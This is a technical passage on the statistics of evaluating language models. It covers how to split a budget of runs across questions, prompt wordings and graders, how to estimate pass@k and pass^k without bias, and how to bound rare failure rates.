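Howard and colleagues find that always-valid intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones. Matching the ordinary width could still take up to four times as many runs, so an evaluator who knows how many runs are needed should fix the number in advance. The penalty is smaller for a finite set such as the 4,400 LiveCodeBench results. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives always-valid intervals for such sets that shrink to a single point once the evaluator has seen every result.

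Early stopping saves the most when the size of a gap is unknown, because large gaps show up quickly. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open models under the fixed-set target, checking all 45 pairs after each full pass through a benchmark. Its method keeps the chance of ever making a false claim about any pair below 5%. On GSM8K, it settled 41 pairs after two passes, or 26,380 answers. The fastest other method with the same guarantee needed six passes. Three closely matched models were still unresolved after 20 passes, so the 237,420 answers from the last 18 passes settled at most one more pair.

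The method needs more passes on small benchmarks. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulations, with 100 questions and neighbouring ability levels 4.5 points apart, it needed 56 passes to detect 90% of the true differences. The method also assumes that results from different questions in the same pass are independent, which would be false if a server fault affected several questions at once. A safer version treats each pass as a single observation. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, that version could not identify the top four models in 20 passes, while the main method identified them in four passes.

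Pilditch's stopping rule has no always-valid guarantee. It uses a Bayesian interval and, in the main tests, ended sampling when the interval was less than 5 points wide or was barely narrowing. The justification is that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior assumptions, and the reason for stopping changes neither. But this does not fix intervals that are too narrow to begin with. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to the limited sample size.

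For pass-or-fail scores, the rule also saved little compared with a fixed plan of three runs per question. It used 73% fewer runs on average than a plan of ten runs per question, or about 2.7 per question, while a fixed plan of three would have used 70% fewer. The largest savings came from tests with continuous scores, where the rule stopped after 54 to 142 results, before it had tried all 200 questions even once.

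## Sharing a budget among questions, prompt wordings and graders

Repeating a run with the same prompt averages out only the randomness in the model's answers. If the prompt's wording happens to suit one model, that model benefits on every run, and its average score differs from what it would get with another wording. Similarly, many benchmarks use a language model to grade open-ended answers, and a lenient grader raises scores on every run.

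How much prompt wording adds to a score's variance depends heavily on which wordings an evaluator accepts as equivalent. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested four wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were too long and got cut off. Messing excluded it because equivalent wordings should ask for the same answer format. Keeping it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the score's variance from 2.7% to 70%.

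Whether other prompt wordings matter also depends on the target. Reproducing a published score requires only the published prompt. Someone who wants to know how well a model handles chemistry questions probably cares about its average over all reasonable wordings, and that average is the target here unless stated otherwise. When two models are compared with the same prompt, any effect the wording has equally on both cancels out.

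### Adding wordings to the variance formula

Suppose an evaluator asks each of N questions in V wordings, with K runs of every combination. Let L be the variance of the model's expected score from one wording to another, and let I be the extra variance that arises because some wordings help on particular questions. Then

**variance of the score = B/N + L/V + I/(NV) + W/(NVK)**

More runs reduce only the last term. If L is 0.0004, the expected score typically shifts by 2 points from one wording to another. An evaluator who uses a single wording can't get the standard error below 2 points, even with unlimited questions and runs.

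By this formula, a run with a new wording is always at least as useful as another run with an old one. Running each question 16 times with one wording costs about the same as running it once with each of 16 wordings. The last term is the same for both plans, but the second plan also divides L and I by 16. However, the evaluator has to write and check the extra wordings, and may lose some of the discount for recently processed text. Without repeated runs, the evaluator also can't separate W from I.

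### Estimating the variances from a pilot

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, is a method for planning such designs. Researchers estimate each variance from a pilot, then use the formula to predict the error of any larger design.

Suppose the pilot has 30 questions, four wordings and two runs of each combination, for a total of 240 runs. The evaluator calculates four quantities, then works down the table, subtracting the noise in each one.

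| Calculated from the pilot | Value | Expected value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the share of the 120 combinations on which the two runs disagree | 0.050 | W | W = 0.050 |
| Variance left among the 120 combination averages after removing question and wording effects | 0.055 | I + W/2 | I = 0.030 |
| Variance of the four wording averages | 0.00223 | L + I/30 + W/60 | L = 0.0004 |
| Variance of the 30 question averages | 0.134 | B + I/4 + W/8 | B = 0.120 |

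The wording averages have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but most of that is noise from using only 30 questions. The estimated effect of wording itself is 2 points. With these estimates, the evaluator can compare plans for the main test, which has a budget of 600 runs.

| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 questions, one wording, three runs | 3.5 points |
| 200 questions, three wordings, one run of each | 2.9 points |
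| 600 questions, one wording, one run | 2.7 points |
| 600 questions, one run, with 200 questions in each of three wordings | 2.2 points |

In the last plan, each question appears in only one wording, so the variance is (B + I + W)/N + L/V. This plan needs no more runs than the third. An evaluator using it to compare two models should give both models the same wording of each question.

L is the least certain estimate because the pilot has only four wordings. If wording averages are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their variance runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. The ranking of plans can be more reliable than the variance estimates used to calculate it. In Messing's simulations under the default settings, the method always identified the most useful change to the design.

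### Three allocations on MMLU

Messing tested the method on MMLU with a pool of 200 questions and three models. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance of the average score in the full design, which used four wordings, three temperatures and eight runs.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between questions in the same category | 72.2% |
| Differences between categories | 7.7% |
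| Questions that suit some models better than others | 10.5% |
| Choice of models | 6.7% |
| Prompt wording, including its interactions | 2.7% |

The figure for wording is low partly because the design averages over four wordings. With only one, wording would contribute four times as much, or about a tenth of the total.

Messing then simulated three ways to use the same number of calls. The first ran each question three times with one wording. The second ran each question once with one wording and so covered more questions. The third began with a pilot of 30 questions and used the variance estimates to choose what to add. It added the other 170 questions first, then more wordings.

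At every budget, the three-run allocation had between 1.6 and 2.4 times the error of the guided one. The one-run allocation did much better until it ran out of questions. Its error then stopped falling because it could not use the rest of the budget, while the guided allocation kept adding wordings and had about half as much error at the larger budgets. An evaluator with thousands of unused questions would therefore gain much less from the pilot.

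The halving also seems to apply to the model's accuracy on those 200 questions rather than on MMLU-style questions in general. If questions contribute about 80% of the variance when estimating general accuracy, extra wordings could not halve the error.

For agents, Messing counts the scaffold as part of the wording, which makes wording a much larger source of error. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six scaffolds. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but intervals that allowed for differences between scaffolds separated none.

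### How many wordings are enough

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step procedure for choosing the number of wordings for a benchmark. There should be enough wordings that, with at least 90% probability, their average score is within 1 point of the average over all acceptable wordings. The same limit applies to the variance.

1. Run a fairly cheap reference model on 100 random versions of the prompt. For multiple-choice tests, the versions differ in the phrasing of the instructions, the order of the answers, their labels and the separators between them.
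2. Draw many random subsets of each size and compare their averages and variances with those of all 100 versions.
3. Find the smallest size at which the subsets reliably meet the limit, and test the other models on that many versions.

They found that the number of wordings needed varied with both the benchmark and the model. For estimating the average alone, a normal approximation gives a rough guide. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between wordings, three wordings are enough, but 2 points requires 11 wordings and 3 points requires 25. The four MMLU wordings that Messing kept differed so little that two would probably be enough.

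The reference runs can be expensive. Lior and colleagues spent $420 on their reference model, Llama 3.3 70B, and $60 to $100 on each of the four other models they ran through paid services. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed more wordings than the 70B model, so an evaluator could use it to get a cautious estimate of the number of wordings needed for less money.

Some of the spread between wordings may be randomness between runs. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, scores from repeated runs with the same wording would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points if W were 0.1. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by giving a language model grader identical prompts but labelling them as different wordings. With two calls per prompt, the usual measure of wording effects was 0.041, although the true value was zero. Subtracting the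 expected randomness brought it to -0.005. The same correction reversed the ranking of two graders by sensitivity to wording.

### More questions or more answers from the same documents

An agent that searches for information adds another level of repetition. The evaluator can repeat the whole search, or keep the documents and ask the model to answer from them again. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared these options with adding questions. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that it has looked up.)

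One experiment compared two search methods on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which both require facts from several documents. One method planned four searches in advance, and the other used earlier results to plan later searches. The experiment measured the difference in F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. Three designs used almost the same number of tokens.

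| Questions | Searches per question, each method | Answers per search | Tokens | Standard error | Search requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 34.20 million | 1.03 points | 5,435 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 34.39 million | 1.18 points | 5,041 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 34.14 million | 1.54 points | 2,128 |

The design with 446 questions was the most precise, with a standard error 33% lower than the design with five answers per search and 12.6% lower than the design with three searches. In the 174-question design, collecting five answers per search instead of one reduced the standard error only from 1.67 points to 1.54. Even with 446 questions, it was unclear which search method was better. The adaptive method scored an estimated 1.66 points higher, with a 95% interval from -0.27 to 3.65.

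The ranking by dollar cost is less clear. More questions still beat more searches when search requests cost between $0 and $1 per thousand, but Ning and colleagues could not tell whether more questions or more answers gave more precision per dollar. With free searches, variance multiplied by total cost was about equal for the two designs, which implies that the five-answer design cost less than half as much for the same number of tokens. The discount for recently processed text is a likely reason.

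A pilot with two searches per question may be enough to predict the error of a similar design, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many searches to run. Ning and colleagues used generalizability theory to predict the three standard errors to within 4% from an earlier pilot of 96 questions, with two searches per question and five answers per search. A simpler rule, which assumed only that the error falls with the square root of the number of questions, was accurate to within 3.5%. In a separate test of 48 questions, the estimated share of variance from differences between searches rose from 16.5% with two searches per question to 55% with five.

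Setting the temperature to zero for the final answers did not remove the need for a larger sample. It reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison barely changed, at 2.38 points compared with 2.36 at a temperature of 0.7.

### A second call or a second grader

When a language model marks the answers, calling the same grader again reduces only the randomness in its marks. Calling a different grader also averages out the graders' different standards and preferences, so it is the better choice if both calls cost the same and both graders are suitable.

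The choice of grader can be the largest source of error. Messing analysed 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three graders. Differences between the graders' average marks accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Using three graders with three wordings each would reduce the standard error by 49% compared with one grader and one wording, at nine times the cost. Using the same three graders with five wordings and eight repeats would raise the cost to 120 times the original but reduce the error by only another 5%.

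In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found a similar limit when comparing systems. If a grader prefers one system's style, marking more answers does not remove the preference. Anand collected marks from nine graders for 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) and measured reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, a typical current grader could reach a reliability of only 0.798 even with unlimited questions. Five current graders could reach 0.8 with 30 questions.

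Anand also calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of grader calls on MT-Bench, based on all nine graders.

| Grader calls | Questions | Graders | Calls per grader for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| 360 | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,080 | 108 | 10 | 1 |

One call per grader was best at every budget. These figures exclude the cost of producing the answers. If an answer costs far more than a mark, as with a long agent run, the evaluator should use fewer questions and get more marks for each answer. The square-root rule for questions and runs also works here, with answers in place of questions and marks in place of runs. If the grader's random variance is a tenth of the remaining variance and an answer costs as much as 100 marks, the best number of marks per answer is √(0.1 × 100), or about three, still from different graders if possible.

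A better marking method can help more than extra calls. Replacing a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers reduced the number of graders needed from 18 to 3. In a smaller test with 11 systems, Anand asked graders to pick the better of two answers, and one grader was enough. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A second call is worthwhile here if it reverses the order of the answers, since a call in the same order would repeat the bias.

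Repeated marks can also make a grader look more consistent than it is. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated calls initially returned a stored copy of the earlier response, so the graders seemed perfectly consistent. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) warns that marks at temperature zero can be nearly identical and so provide little information about a grader's variance. Feng and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the randomness between one grader's calls, but its sensitivity to wording rose nearly fivefold. Repeated calls with the same wording can't average out that sensitivity, so the evaluator would need more wordings.

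### Uneven grading and other targets

Some evaluators need an accurate mark for every answer, for example to select training data. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, aim to minimise the largest error among all the marks. Their method first calls the judge equally often for each answer, then gives each further call to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. Each answer's share of the calls therefore becomes roughly proportional to the variance of its marks. Neyman allocation makes the share proportional to the square root of the variance, because it minimises the error of the average mark.

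Saha and colleagues simulated the method using stored marks that two small graders had given 1,000 responses on four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. When GPT-4.1 Nano marked helpfulness, the method's largest error was 0.27 points after 50,000 calls, compared with 0.29 after 100,000 calls divided equally. They conclude that the method needs about half as many calls. This held in four of the eight combinations of grader and quality. In the other four, the method's error with half the calls was 6% to 22% higher than the error from dividing the full number equally.

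These budgets amount to 50 or 100 calls per answer, which would be wasteful for a benchmark average because averaging 1,000 answers already divides the variance from the grader's randomness by 1,000.

Feng and colleagues describe an unusual case in which repeated calls can be better than more questions. They compared two voting schemes, each using four grader calls, to see which more accurately reflected a grader's verdicts. One used two wordings, each with the candidate answers in both orders. The other used four wordings, two in each order. Testing a question once took 12 calls, one for each combination of six wordings and two orders. The table shows how often a simulated test with 1,536 calls favoured the wrong scheme.

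| Questions | Calls per combination | Wrong choice, similar questions | Wrong choice, varied questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| 64 | 2 | 18.6% | 12.3% |
| 32 | 4 | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| 16 | 8 | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 2.1% | 12.7% |

When the better scheme was nearly the same for every question, 16 calls per combination worked best. When it varied between questions, the best design was 32 questions with four calls per combination. Repeats help here because the calculation multiplies two noisy estimates, and the product of their errors adds a variance term that falls with the square of the number of calls per combination. An average score has no such term, so this result is not a reason to repeat calls for an ordinary benchmark.

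The target also determines how many human raters an evaluator needs. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) found that adding items helps most when the target is the majority vote, while capturing the range of opinion takes more raters per item, often more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) also found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for reliable significance tests with many common metrics.

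## Success in k attempts: measures that require repeated runs

One run per question is enough to estimate an average score, though the estimate may be rough. Other scores depend on the results of several attempts at the same question, so the evaluator has to repeat runs and decide how many are enough. Unless stated otherwise, this section covers estimating scores on the benchmark's fixed set of questions.

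The most common of these scores is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work that a program can check, because a user can keep trying until an answer passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They generated 200 programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, or 32,800 for one model at one temperature, and estimated pass@k for k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

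The best temperature depended on k. For a smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures produce more varied programs, which helps pass@100 because only one of the 100 programs has to work. Reporting both scores at their best temperatures therefore takes two sets of runs.

A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose from 100 programs. When they instead chose the program with the highest average token probability, Codex-S solved 44.5%.

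### Estimating pass@k without bias

The obvious method is to run each question k times and count the questions with at least one success. This is unbiased but noisy, because each question contributes only a 0 or a 1. The Codex method runs each question K times, with K larger than k, and uses every possible set of k runs. Here s is the number of the K runs that succeed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

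1. Pick any k of the K runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1-p)^k.
2. This holds for every set of k runs, so the share of sets that contain only failures also has a mean of (1-p)^k.
3. There are C(K, k) sets in total, and C(K-s, k) of them contain only failures.

The chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that all k fail, so

**estimated pass@k = 1 - C(K-s, k)/C(K, k)**

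The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its questions.

Substituting the observed success rate s/K for p in 1-(1-p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, a question with p = 0.5 has a true pass@2 of 0.75. With two runs, the substitution gives 0 for no successes, 0.75 for one and 1 for two. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the mean estimate is 0.625. The unbiased estimates are 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. The substitution is biased because it can count the same recorded failure as two separate attempts.

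With ten runs and p = 0.3, the true pass@5 is 83.2%, but the shortcut gives 76.0% on average. Running each question more times would reduce this bias, but adding more questions would not.

### pass^k as a measure of reliability

A customer-service agent usually gets one attempt per customer, so it needs to succeed every time. For this purpose, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. Their benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, in which a language model plays the customer. A program compares the final state of the database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The same counting argument as before gives

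**estimated pass^k = C(s, k)/C(K, k)**

GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. At the reported $0.61 per task for the agent and the simulated customer, one pass through the retail tasks costs about $70, and the eight passes needed for pass^8 cost about $560. (The paper puts one pass at around $200, which fits three passes better.)

The average score alone can't predict pass^8. If GPT-4o had a 61.2% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would be 2%. The measured value is much higher because GPT-4o almost always succeeds on some tasks. The table shows three benchmarks on which a model averages 50%.

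| Success probabilities | Average score | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on half the questions, 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.5 on every question | 50% | 97% | 3% |

One run per question isn't enough to distinguish these, but two are enough for k = 2. Since W is the mean of p - p², pass@2 equals the average score plus W, and pass^2 equals the average score minus W. An evaluator who has made two runs per question to estimate W can therefore calculate both measures without more runs.

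The gap between pass@k and pass^k grows with k. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for an agent that averaged 34.4%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and found that the ranking also changes with the measure. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average score but second on pass^20.

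That paper estimates pass^20 with the shortcut (s/K)^k and reports 11.75% for GPT-5.2, with a 95% interval from 9.0% to 14.5%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut is too high on average. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs adds 0.36 to the total under the shortcut and nothing under the unbiased formula. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 of the 507 tasks, so the unbiased estimate is 8.7%, which is below the reported interval.

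Milletarì and Kundu also used the benchmark to compare a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised its average score by 4 to 15 points in the five business areas. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer significant, and at pass@20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve, which average scores alone would not have shown.

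### Why k runs are barely enough

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs of one question. For pass@5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 - 21/252 = 0.917. For pass^2, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate is 0.067. For pass^5, the estimate is 0 because only three runs succeeded, but if p is 0.3, all five runs would still succeed in about 1 of every 400 sets of five.

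With fewer than k runs, there are no sets of k runs to count, and no other formula can give an unbiased estimate of pass^k for every p. The expected value of anything calculated from K runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most K, but pass^k is p^k, which has degree k.

With exactly k runs per question, there is only one set of k, so the estimate for each question is 0 or 1. This is like having one run per question, except that each result takes k runs to produce. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance for any larger number of runs K by working out how much two randomly chosen sets of k runs overlap. The table applies their formula to 100 questions that each have p = 0.2, for which the true pass@5 is 67%.

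| Runs per question (K) | Standard error of the average score | Standard error of pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The same standard errors apply to pass^5 when every p is 0.8. Going from five runs to ten cuts the variance of pass@5 by 62%. Using the ten runs as two separate sets of five would cut it by half, and the rest of the reduction comes from averaging over the overlapping sets as well.

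*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that 2k to 4k runs per question are stable enough, but this depends on the number of questions. With that many runs, the standard error is 2.9 to 1.9 points for the 100 questions above, but would be 5.3 to 3.5 points for a 30-question exam with the same p.

Many evaluators make only k runs per task to save money. *WRIT* (2026) runs each task four times and reports pass^4. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, runs each of its 75 tasks three times and reports pass^3. Even three runs per task add up to 6,750 runs across its 30 agent setups. With so few tasks and runs, the standard error of a pass^3 score could be as high as 5.8 percentage points. Providers' prices also limit the choice of k. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, a code-writing model, used 200 runs per problem for open models but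 only 20 for models behind a paid service, which is too few to estimate pass@100.

Under the population target, extra runs cannot remove the error from testing a limited sample of problems, just as they cannot for an average score. With exactly 100 runs per problem, Codex's pass@100 of 70.2% would have had a standard error of 3.6 points. The second hundred runs probably reduced that error only slightly, because pass@100 on most problems is likely to be close to 0 or 1.

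### Stopping early and extrapolating

An evaluator who wants only pass@k can stop running a question after its first success, and one who wants only pass^k can stop after the first failure. For pass^3 on a task with p = 0.3, stopping early takes an average of 1.39 runs instead of three. Cheng and colleagues prove that this saving isn't guaranteed, because it is always possible that the deciding result will come on the last attempt. Stopping early also leaves the evaluator with only a 0 or a 1 for each question.

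For very large k, even k runs may cost too much. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict pass@k from far fewer runs. They assume that the success probability p follows a beta distribution across questions, fit its parameters α and β to the observed counts, and calculate the average of 1-(1-p)^k under the fitted distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already shown that, under a beta distribution, the share of unsolved questions eventually falls in proportion to k^(-α).

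The method gives each new run to the question with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties in favour of the one with the fewest runs. Easy questions matter little when k is large, because a model whose chance of success per attempt, p, is 0.25 or 0.75 is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues calculate that, if every p were known, the best number of runs per question for a simpler estimator would be proportional to √(p(1-p)^(2k-1)), which is Neyman allocation when k = 1 and peaks at p = 0.005 when k = 100.

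The method was tested on recorded results with 10,000 runs for each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from programming contests, mathematics competitions and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where "success" means the model complies. In one comparison, each method had 10,000 runs in total, or 50 to 100 per problem. The usual method, which fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier beta method underestimated pass@k for large k. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others', so its typical error was less than a third as large.

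The method assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution. If they don't, the prediction settles on a wrong value however many runs the evaluator adds. In one simulation, the method predicted pass@1,000 from 256 runs of 64 problems with a typical error of about 0.2 points, but the simulated probabilities came from a beta distribution. The method also requires independent attempts, which excludes agents that learn from earlier failures. The researchers could not check predictions for problems with a success probability below about 1 in 10,000, and they had difficulty isolating the benefit of the uneven allocation on real data.

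### Ranking models by average success instead

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers stop using pass@k to rank models. They apply the Bayesian method for small exams to each question separately, so after s successes in K runs, the estimate of p is (s + 1)/(K + 2). They then average these estimates over the questions and calculate an interval for the average under the fixed-set target.

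One study ran 20 models 80 times on each of four mathematics competitions. For 11 of the models, it measured how many runs each ranking method needed before its ranking permanently matched the one from all 80 runs. On HMMT 2025, a Bayesian method needed 44.2 runs on average, compared with 69.5 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, they needed 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, neither method's ranking reliably settled within 80 runs. With all 20 models included, the ranking didn't settle on any of the four competitions.

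This comparison favours the Bayesian method because the reference ranking is based on average success. A model can do better than another on average but be less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts, so pass@8 may correctly rank the two differently. A fairer test would compare pass@8 from a few runs with pass@8 from many.

The paper also proves that the Bayesian estimate ranks models exactly as the plain average does, so the faster convergence is an argument for average scores in general. The estimates can be misleading when K is small, because each is pulled towards 50%. A model that gets 90% of its answers right is estimated at 63% after one run per question, 77% after four and 89% after 80. The interval is more useful than the estimate. In a simulation with 30 questions and two models whose true scores were 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 runs per question put the models in the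 right order 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 runs per question, or 5,970 answers per model.

### Rare failures and the 3/n rule

An agent that succeeds in every run may still have a true success rate below 100%, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. To find what a clean record does prove, let f be the failure rate. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1-f)^n. The 95% upper limit on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

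**(1-f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n**

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about -3 and ln(1-f) is about -f when f is small. The table gives the exact limits, with costs at τ-bench's $0.61 per run.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | $5 |
| 20 | 14% | $12 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $61 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $183 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,830 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $18,300 |

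GPT-5.2 could therefore still have a failure rate of up to 14% on each of the 44 tasks where it succeeded 20 times out of 20. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and an agent usually needs a much lower rate than that to get through them. With a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of doing so, and with 1 in 10,000, a 74% chance. If there is one failure in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so allowing for one failure takes about 4,700 runs.

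The runs can be spread over several requests. If 30 requests are run 100 times each and every run succeeds, the 0.1% limit applies to the average failure rate on those 30 requests, not to requests in general. Suppose an agent always fails on a kind of request that makes up 1% of the total. A random sample of 30 requests has a 74% chance of including none of that kind, in which case repeating the sample would never reveal the problem. When the target is the failure rate across the whole population of requests, n has to be the number of different requests, so an evaluator with 3,000 runs should use each on a new one.
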